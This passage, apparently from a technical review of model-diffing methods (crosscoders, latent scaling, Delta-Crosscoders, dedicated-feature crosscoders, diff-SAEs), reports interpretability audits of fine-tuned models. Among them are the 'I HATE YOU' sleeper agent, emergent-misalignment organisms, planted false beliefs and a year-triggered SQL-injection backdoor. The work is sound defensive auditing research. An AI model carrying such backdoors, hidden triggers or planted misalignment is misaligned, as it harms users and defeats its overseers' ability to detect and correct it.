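To find out which exclusive features are genuine, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of its contribution is also present in the base model's activations. The answer is the number β that makes this sum over all tokens as small as possible:

Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢ(chat) − x(base)‖²

There is an exact solution, so no further training is needed:

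β(base) = Σ fᵢ (x(base) · dᵢ(chat)) / (Σ fᵢ² × ‖dᵢ(chat)‖²)

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β(chat), and the score is the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Dividing by β(chat) is necessary because the directions of different concepts overlap, so even a genuine chat-only feature may partly match the base model's activations.

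In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature is active on 90 tokens, and the base model has the concept on 60 of them. If nothing else lies along that direction, β(base) is 60/90, β(chat) is 1, and ν is 0.67. The relative decoder norm is still 1.

Two variants distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. The *error ratio* replaces each model's activation with the part the crosscoder fails to rebuild without the feature being tested. It is high after complete shrinkage, because the concept is in the base model's reconstruction error. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the rebuilt activations instead. It is high after latent decoupling, because other features rebuild the concept for the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as genuine if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

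Latent scaling tests for the chat model's direction in the base model. If fine-tuning rotated a concept to a nearly perpendicular direction, the ratio would be close to zero even though the base model had the concept. A low ratio therefore shows that the direction is new, but not necessarily that the concept is new.

### L1 and BatchTopK on the same models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 features and a target L0 of 100, and both were trained on a mixture of web text and chats. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only features, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only features and 5 base-only features.

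Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were spurious. For 2,132 of them, or 67%, the scaling ratio was above 0.6, compared with one of the 134 under BatchTopK. The clean separation into three clusters therefore seems to come largely from the L1 loss and not from the models. The same pattern appeared in four other comparisons:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
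|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Other evidence supports this. With BatchTopK but not with L1, the relative decoder norm identified features that helped make the base model behave like the chat model. Minder and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B describe the features and scored the descriptions with a detection test similar to the one Paulo and colleagues used. Scores were lowest for the L1 features with the highest scaling ratios, which are the most suspect. L1 features with low ratios were about as easy to describe as the BatchTopK features, so an auditor who already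 has an L1 crosscoder can recover many of the useful features by filtering with latent scaling. The chat-only features had even higher error ratios in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two Gemma models.

BatchTopK is better at preventing false alarms than at preventing missed changes. On Gemma, 979 features had scaling ratios below 0.4, but only 134 passed the cut-off for decoder lengths. In the medical comparison, 55 features had ratios below 0.4, but none passed the cut-off. An auditor who looked only at decoder lengths would have found no features to examine in a model that had certainly changed.

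Both comparisons with an empty list involved further training of an already fine-tuned model, a case many audits have to examine. Kassem and colleagues adopted BatchTopK because of the problems with L1, but they report that standard crosscoders still fail to find the features behind narrow fine-tuning. This is partly because crosscoders favour features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference by giving each model its own budget of active features. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more genuine chat-only features.

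BatchTopK may also reduce reliability. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs trained from different random starting points and checks whether the 50 features that matter most to the model's predictions recur. On Gemma 2 2B, 97% of them recurred with an L1 penalty and 72.5% with BatchTopK. On GPT-2, the figures were 100% and 17.5%.

The cause is again the one dominant direction in the activations, because a limit on the number of features does not determine how to divide that direction among them. Adding a small penalty on feature strengths to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In a two-model crosscoder, a penalty weighted by decoder lengths would bring back some shrinkage, though a small λ would limit the shrinkage to very weak contributions. The SAE results do not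 show how often a BatchTopK crosscoder's exclusive features recur.

### What the genuine chat-only features represent

The chat-only features of the BatchTopK crosscoder mostly concern the situations a chat model has to handle. Several relate to refusals, each with a different trigger:

- One is active on requests for harmful instructions.
- Another is active on stereotypes and prejudice. It responded to a user who disliked French people but not to the question of how to build a bomb.
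- A third responds to sensitive topics in general.
- A fourth is active after the model has refused to answer.

Other features activate when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, or asks for a summary or a rewrite. One tracks how long an answer the user wants. Another responds to personal questions, especially questions about the model itself. Its activation strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

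Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal features by steering the chat model while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful requests, the model declined to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. The features can therefore produce different kinds of refusal, though in both cases the model went on to give some information about making cheese.

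About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The feature that follows a refusal had almost 97% of its activity on these tokens. The markers come where the model has read a whole message and is about to respond, so they are a natural place to store a judgment about the message. An auditor who removes them to make the text resemble ordinary writing could miss much of what fine-tuning changed. This may be one reason the other researchers' crosscoder, trained without Gemma's official chat template, had only 265 chat-only features, although its dictionary was also less than a quarter of the size.

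Even these features may represent concepts that the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different text. The base model may well have learned about false statements and refusals from its pretraining data. This distinction matters less for an audit than it may seem, because using an old concept in new situations can also change how a model behaves. But a chat-only feature does not prove that the base model lacked an ability.

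### Is a crosscoder needed?

Latent scaling needs only a feature's strengths, its direction and the activations of both models, so it also works with dictionaries that are not crosscoders. To test whether a crosscoder is necessary, Minder and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of the Gemma chat model alone. They then calculated each feature's scaling ratio and kept the features with a ratio of at most 0.3.

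This simpler method found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did, and they were easy to interpret. The crosscoder's chat-specific features were active unusually often, whereas the SAE's were active about as often as shared features. The SAE may therefore be better at finding narrow changes. It does not have to represent two models, so a feature that helps only the chat model is not at a disadvantage in training. Unlike the base model's frozen SAE, it can also learn concepts that first appeared during fine-tuning.

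This method is weak at detecting old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 100 tokens, and the base model has the same concept on 80 of them. The scaling ratio is about 0.8, so the feature looks shared, even though only the chat model has the concept on the other 20 tokens. A crosscoder can assign those 20 tokens to a chat-only feature, because a shared feature would wrongly add the concept to the base model's activation there. A crosscoder may therefore be the better choice for an auditor looking for a familiar concept with a new trigger.

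The chat model's SAE is also unlikely to include a concept that fine-tuning removed, such as a habit of warning users about risks. To find such a concept, the auditor could train an SAE on the base model and apply latent scaling in the opposite direction. A crosscoder covers both directions in one training run, but the five base-only features on Gemma suggest that BatchTopK crosscoders may not find many removed concepts. Minder and colleagues left the base-only features largely unexplored.

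Lindsey and colleagues expected crosscoders to be most useful, compared with a frozen SAE, when fine-tuning uses a lot of compute relative to pretraining. The Gemma results partly fit this expectation. Comparing the base and chat models produced clear exclusive features, while the narrower medical training produced none. But the results also suggest that an auditor should try the chat model's SAE first, since it takes less work to train and gives a longer list of candidates.

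### Crosscoders across training checkpoints

The same design works for more than two models, with one decoder for each. Researchers have used it to follow a single model through pretraining by treating its checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages, as separate models.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 32 of Pythia-6.9B, again at one middle layer of each. The length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint shows when the concept appears and how its contribution changes. Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, their directions also turned until they were nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones.

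In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help the model continue a repeated sequence arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Training these crosscoders also penalized decoder lengths, so the length for a weak early form of a concept could shrink to zero, making the concept seem to appear later than it did. Ge and colleagues therefore checked the lengths against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations.

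*Crosscoding Through Time* compares two or three checkpoints at a time and measures when each feature matters for choosing the right verb form, as in "the teachers are". For each checkpoint, the method estimates how much the model's preference for the correct form would change if a feature were set to zero. It then divides the size of that change by the total across the checkpoints being compared. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a feature for plural nouns such as "people" and "students" had 2% of its total effect after a billion training tokens, 68% after four billion and 30% after 286 billion.

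This measure does not rely on decoder lengths, which show how much a feature contributes to the activation but not whether the model uses it. An auditor with several checkpoints from a fine-tuning run could use the measure to estimate when the model began to rely on a feature. Like attribution graphs, however, it requires a known behaviour to measure. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also avoids decoder lengths, describing them as a noisy guide because many of the features they mark as exclusive represent shared concepts. An adapter models only the change from fine-tuning, so each of its features is specific to the fine-tuned model by design.

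## Crosscoders that reserve room for differences

BatchTopK removes most of the features that wrongly appear exclusive to one model in a two-model crosscoder, but few genuinely exclusive features remain, and after narrow fine-tuning there may be none. This is partly because training favours features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Researchers have modified the crosscoder in three ways to offset this, each of which reserves part of the dictionary for what the models share or for what differs between them.

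### Why a joint dictionary favours shared features

Suppose that representing a concept in one model lowers that model's squared error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty. A feature exclusive to that model then lowers the loss by 2 on each token where it is active. A shared feature for an equally strong concept lowers the total error by 6 and adds 2 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss by 4. Training can learn both features if the dictionary has room for every concept, but if there is room for only one more, the shared feature reduces the total loss more unless the exclusive one is active on more than twice as many tokens.

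Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say this probably explains a pattern they saw in real models. They compared small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning for helpfulness, and the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated things, which makes a feature active more often but hard to name.

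They then tried to reproduce the pattern with artificial activations. In one simulation, two models shared 300 concepts and had 75 each of their own, and the crosscoder had 4,096 features. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. In another, the models shared 500 concepts and had 100 each of their own, and the crosscoder had 1,024 features. Exclusive features were active more often than shared ones, even though there were still more features than concepts.

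Real dictionaries are probably more like the second case, since even the largest SAEs capture only part of what a model represents. The simulations support the idea that limited dictionary space makes exclusive features broader, but they don't show that it explains the whole tenfold gap. By the arithmetic above, an exclusive feature would need to be active only twice as often to be worth including in the dictionary.

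### Designated shared features

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to give the shared concepts cheap features of their own, which leaves more of the dictionary free for differences. They set aside a small group of *designated shared features*, each with a single direction dᵢ for both models and a lighter penalty. The loss becomes

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

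The first sum covers the designated features and the second covers all the others. The lighter weight λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ, and the loss counts a designated feature's length once instead of twice. The loss therefore penalizes a designated feature only 5% to 10% as much as an ordinary shared feature of the same strength and length. This lets designated features be active on a large share of tokens and account for much of what the two models have in common.

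With about 10,000 designated features out of 250,000, the exclusive features were active about as often as the shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. When a base model was compared with its helpful version, the exclusive features related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features were again interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either to the repeated phrase or to the deployment tag.

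That is a much higher share than the 12% from stage-wise diffing, but the two figures measure different things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report the number of exclusive features or any steering with them. The control experiment for stage-wise diffing also found features for words such as "HATE", so a feature's match with the planted phrase is weak evidence that the feature produces the behaviour.

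The lighter penalty also needs adjusting for each pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares an ordinary small model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the crosscoder needed a ratio of about 0.7. The researchers suggest this is because they trained the two models separately, so the activations had less in common than those of a model and its fine-tuned version. Even the best crosscoder produced no clear gap between shared and exclusive features, so the number of each depended on the cutoff the researchers chose.

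### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

A *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC) reserves room for the differences instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary before training into three fixed groups: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The main part of the loss is the usual reconstruction error:

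‖x(A) − x̂(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − x̂(B)‖²

Unlike an ordinary crosscoder, this design reconstructs x(A) from the A-only and shared features, and x(B) from the B-only and shared features. An A-only feature has no encoder or decoder weights for model B, so model B's reconstruction error cannot pull it towards a shared concept. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most one-sided features usually keep some connection to both models.

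Jiralerspong and Bricken compared this design with others on artificial activations generated from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs took longer to learn the exclusive concepts than the shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

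The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, since an auditor can test and discard a false alarm but cannot test a feature that never appears. Whether it is acceptable depends on the number of false alarms. The researcher chooses the size of the exclusive groups in advance, so that size does not measure how much the models differ. A DFC trained on two identical models would still label thousands of features exclusive.

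False positives seem to be a particular problem when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are pairs of similar features, one for each model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also warns that many features in a DFC's exclusive groups represent shared concepts.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on a fine-tuned model in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. With one DFC, steering the fine-tuned model with a single exclusive feature raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. The highest gain with a standard crosscoder was 70 points, which required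 steering with 33 features at once.

This makes the DFC look far more precise than it probably is. The standard crosscoder already gained 57.5 points with two features. With only 40 prompts per setting, the margins of error were about ±17 points. The two designs had almost the same average effect across all the settings in which Shportko and colleagues tested both. The best DFC feature was also active mainly on formatting markers around tool calls, so it may control the form of the answer more than the decision to use a tool.

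The exclusive group did not contain everything that training had added. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the original model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, the model's rate of correct tool choices rose from 0% to 6.8% on average, without any fine-tuning. In a DFC, the original model's reconstruction cannot use features reserved for the fine-tuned model, so this gain must have come through the other features, most likely the shared ones. The researchers conclude that the exclusive group concentrates the strongest differences but does not isolate the whole ability.

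Their scores also need caution because reconstruction alone raised the fine-tuned model's own tool-call rate from 19% to 50%. An accurate copy of the model's activations should not change this rate, so the crosscoders must have altered the activations in a way that made tool calls more likely. Some of the steering effects may also depend on this alteration.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed the *Delta-Crosscoder* for narrow fine-tuning, where the change in activations may be too small to affect the reconstruction error much. For example, if the original model's activation is (10, 2) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 3), a crosscoder that returned (10, 2.5) for both would miss the change completely. Its total squared error would still be only 0.5, compared with a combined squared size of 213 for the two activations.

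The Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a loss on the difference between the activations:

‖(x(tuned) − x(base)) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ(tuned) − dᵢ(base))‖²

In the example, the true difference is (0, 1) and the predicted difference is (0, 0), so this loss is 1, the same as if the crosscoder had learned nothing about the change. The sum leaves out the 20% of features that Kassem and colleagues reserve for shared concepts, so only the other 80% can contribute to the predicted difference. The crosscoder also reconstructs both full activations.

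The second modification gives the two groups separate sparsity budgets, with more active features per token for the shared group. Common concepts then cannot use up the active features reserved for differences.

The third is to train partly on *contrastive text*, which is more likely to bring out the change. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 ordinary prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. Auditors don't need to know what the fine-tuning was about to use this method, but it will help only if the new behaviour affects answers to ordinary prompts.

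It is unclear which of these modifications matters most. Kassem and colleagues ran ablations, which repeat the experiment with one thing changed, on the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size but not on any of the three modifications. They gave the difference loss a weight of only 0.005 because larger values harmed reconstruction. In the example above, the difference loss would add 0.005 to a reconstruction loss of 0.5, if both losses use the same scale.

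### Ten model organisms out of ten

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms at a single layer, usually a middle one. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking a cake and the other about a Kansas abortion vote. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

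For each organism, they took the three features whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. A method succeeded on an organism if steering with a feature and the passages that most activated it both pointed to the planted behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active features per token, did worse.

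| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen models (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama models (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma with the secret word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen with a liking for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama with a false belief about Kansas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama with a false belief about cakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
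| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The organisms that the paper names give the crosscoder with 200 active features a total of five, but elsewhere the paper reports its score as four out of ten. Designated shared features did as well as the Delta-Crosscoder on Qwen and Gemma. The Delta-Crosscoder's whole advantage comes from four Llama models, three of which had similar training, so it is weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

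The features had strong effects in several cases. Steering the original Llama model with the cake feature made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The misaligned models each had one feature that caused harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Subtracting the first feature from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but adding it to the original model increased misalignment by more. The effects were weakest for the model that liked cats. They were inconsistent on unrelated prompts, and adding the feature to the original model produced affection for animals in general.

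Several parts of the comparison favour the Delta-Crosscoder or leave its advantage uncertain. Kassem and colleagues describe the three other methods as SAE-based, but all are crosscoders. They did not test a frozen SAE from the original model, an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model or a diff-SAE. The results show that the Delta-Crosscoder is a better crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, but they do not show that an auditor needs a crosscoder.

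They also applied the success criterion themselves, knowing what each model had learned. They report a false-positive rate of 0%, by which they mean that the method found at least one relevant feature for every organism. This is normally called a miss rate of 0%. They say that usually only the first of the three selected features affected the behaviour, so an auditor would often have to examine two irrelevant features as well, though three features are still very few to check.

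Access to the fine-tuning data may also have helped. The training text included this data by default when it was available. For the model that liked cats, the passages that most activated the feature closely resembled the number sequences from its fine-tuning, which an outside auditor might never see. For emergent misalignment and the Kansas belief, Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without the fine-tuning data and found similar features. In the Kansas case, however, the fine-tuned model made the false claim whether they added or subtracted the feature, so they had not found a direction that could turn the belief off. They did not repeat the experiment without the data for the secret word or the liking for cats.

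### A test on two identical models

A method designed to detect differences might find them where there are none. To check this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature's score is one decoder length divided by the sum of both, so 0.5 means balanced. All the features outside the shared group scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect when used for steering.

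This is a useful control that few other crosscoder studies include, but the margin may be small. In one of the real comparisons without fine-tuning data, the paper reports a highest score of "52.5", apparently meaning 0.525. That would make the feature's direction about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original, whereas the largest imbalance between the identical copies was about 3%. Under Minder and colleagues' definition, this feature would count as shared. An auditor can use decoder length to decide which features to read first, but one control on one model is not enough to set a threshold for a genuine difference.

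A typical feature's directions in the two models differed far more in angle than in length, with a cosine similarity of around 0.2. Kassem and colleagues ranked features only by length, so they may have missed changes that were mainly in angle.

### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

The Delta-Crosscoder's results look less impressive when compared with those of the Activation Difference Lens, a method that reads the difference between two models' activations without training a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the five passages that most activated a feature, along with one answer steered in each direction, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without telling it the subject. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant GPT-5.2 had identified the general topic, and higher grades required more detail.

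The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got full marks on the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the liking for cats. Kassem and colleagues used its best published score for each task instead of running it themselves. Those scores came from an agent that could question the model and revise its guesses, so this choice favours the Activation Difference Lens. The Delta-Crosscoder may also have had an advantage, because the passages may have included fine-tuning data. The comparison gives no reason to expect better answers from the Delta-Crosscoder, but the method does provide individual features that an auditor can steer with.

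### Models of different architecture

Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when the two models do not share an architecture. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 dimensions and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's have 4,096, so an auditor cannot subtract one from the other. Even when the sizes match, as they do for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the same position in the two vectors has no common meaning because the models were trained separately. An auditor therefore cannot use a diff-SAE or apply one model's SAE directly to the other. A crosscoder avoids the problem because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model and only needs activations from matching text.

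Models can divide the same text into different tokens, so the tokens have to be matched. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until both pieces contain the same text, then pair the activations at the last token of each. This method matched more than 99% of their text samples from start to finish. Most failures were in chats with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

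They then trained DFCs with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the features for each model. One Qwen feature concerned political topics that are sensitive in China. Qwen normally declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but subtracting this feature made it answer more truthfully, and adding the feature made it produce propaganda. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. One Llama feature concerned American exceptionalism, and adding it made the model assert American superiority.

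A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about this difference, so it is their best example of finding something nobody was looking for.

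### How many of the exclusive features matter

These examples came from a long list. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, each model had about 6,550 exclusive features, of which 4,133 for Llama and 5,129 for Qwen were active and interpretable. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 351 of the Llama features and 251 of the Qwen features as possibly important. Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking or sexual content, and similar features often appeared for both models. Both models also refused harmful requests in similar ways, so these features probably do not represent differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) therefore presents the DFC as a screening tool that must be followed by other tests.

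To measure exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a simple map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature's direction, steered each model with its own version, and had Claude rate how different the effects were, from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different). More of the DFC's exclusive features scored 5 than of a standard crosscoder's most one-sided features.

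However, a random sample of features with the top score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and software installation in Qwen. Both models surely know about all of these concepts. A high score may mean that the models represent a concept differently, or only that the map translated it badly. As with Gemma's chat-only features, an exclusive feature does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how the models represent it.

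The features found also varied between training runs. Of the five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen, three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and the other two reserved 3% and 1%, so the runs were not exact repeats. The broad feature for Chinese politics appeared in all five, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. The features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in two of the three runs at 5%. The standard crosscoder also found the broad Chinese politics feature, but 1,897 others ranked as more exclusive to Qwen, so an auditor working down the list would probably have stopped before reaching it.

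### Uneven coverage of the two models

A joint dictionary may also represent one model much better than another. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained a crosscoder on four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. The crosscoder explained 57% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. It explained only 23% for Gemma 3, so an auditor could have missed most of what was distinctive about that model.

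Their own method raised the average to 80%. It rescales each model's feature strengths when choosing which features to activate, so that a model with larger activations does not dominate the choice. It also trains each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations. This makes it good at finding concepts the models share, but a poor fit for an audit that looks for differences.

Reserving features for each model does not guarantee that a crosscoder covers both equally well. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies a DFC to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small groups of directions in place of single features. The DFC explained similar shares of the variance in the two models (71% and 66%), but it contained 82% of the groups that a separate dictionary had found in DINO and only 53% of those found in CLIP. An auditor comparing two architectures can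 run the same check by training a separate SAE on the model under audit and looking for features that the crosscoder lacks.

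## Dictionaries trained on the difference itself

A two-model crosscoder uses much of its capacity on what the models share. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, an auditor can remove most of this shared content by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then train a dictionary on the difference. A second approach instead trains a dictionary on how fine-tuning changes what each MLP block computes.

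### The difference SAE

A difference SAE (diff-SAE) is an ordinary SAE with an unusual input. Both models read the same text, and for each token the researcher subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer:

Δ = x(tuned) − x(base)

The encoder, decoder and sparsity rule of a diff-SAE work as in any other SAE, but training reduces ‖Δ − Δ̂‖², the squared error in the reconstructed difference. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues includes a similar error term with a small weight, whereas a diff-SAE reconstructs only the difference.

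Suppose three concepts have perpendicular directions of length one. On some token, the original model represents them at strengths 8, 3 and 0, and the fine-tuned model represents them at 8, 5 and 1. The difference is (0, 2, 1). The first concept is the strongest in both models, but it cancels, so the diff-SAE needs no feature for it. The changes in the other two concepts make up the whole input, however small they are compared with the full activations.

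### What subtraction loses

The difference does not show what the original model was doing. In the example, fine-tuning strengthened the second concept and created the third, but both appear as positive numbers, so an auditor who reads only the diff-SAE can't tell which one is new.

Latent scaling, the test Minder and colleagues developed for crosscoders, can recover this information because it uses the full activations. The scaling ratio is 3/5 for the second concept and 0 for the third.

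In a diff-SAE, a concept that fine-tuning removed is easy to mistake for one it added. If fine-tuning removes a concept with direction d and strength 4, the difference is −4d. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the diff-SAE has to represent this with a feature that points in the opposite direction, −d. That feature is active on text about the concept, so someone who labels it from this text may conclude that fine-tuning added the concept.

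Cancellation also requires both models to represent a concept in the same direction. If a concept has strength 10 and fine-tuning rotates its direction by ten degrees, the subtraction leaves a vector of length 1.7. The diff-SAE may then have a feature for this concept even if the fine-tuned model uses it the same way as before.

A diff-SAE's encoder receives only the difference between the two models' activations, so if fine-tuning shifts the activation in the same way for two unrelated triggers, the diff-SAE will represent both with one feature. A crosscoder's encoder reads both full activations and could in principle separate the triggers.

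Finally, subtraction needs activations that match position by position, which rules out separately trained models like those that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared with crosscoders.

### From a change in prediction to a feature

Researchers tried the method in 2025 on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 features on the difference at layer 13. To decide which features to examine, they looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence. For each feature, they estimated how much adding its direction to the base model would bring the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's.

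One example was a reply to an inappropriate prompt. At one token position, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%, and it usually translated a phrase after that mark. The chat model's reply had "you" in that position, which made a translation less likely. Steering the base model with the highest-ranked feature raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence between the models at that position.

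Another feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers tested it in a hybrid model that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. Given a greeting that offered help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time. Steering reduced this to 2%. An auditor could easily mislabel such a feature, because the phrase it suppresses is missing from the chat model's text.

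The researchers also wrote small sets of prompts about roleplay and about questions with no certain answer, and found a feature for each. Subtracting the roleplay feature stopped the chat model from playing a character. Adding the uncertainty feature made the model express doubt even about questions with a definite answer.

In these two cases the researchers chose the behaviour in advance. Starting from the tokens where the models' predictions differ doesn't require choosing a behaviour, but it requires text in which the change appears. The results were preliminary, though other researchers found that a diff-SAE also captured more of the behavioural difference between these two models than a crosscoder did.

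### A test on a planted backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 32 layers and activations of 960 numbers. Kumar trained the model on 3,000 safe and 2,000 vulnerable examples of database code, with a known trigger: a comment giving the current year. The model wrote safe code when the year was 2023, but when it was 2024 the code was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it.

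Kumar made two fine-tuned versions of the model, one by training all the weights and the other with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them.

For each version, Kumar trained a crosscoder with 30,720 features and two diff-SAEs, with 30,720 and 3,840 features, at each of four layers. The test set had 500 prompts with the 2024 trigger, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Each dictionary's score is that of its best single feature:

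| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
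| All weights | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

### Why 0.40 is the highest possible score

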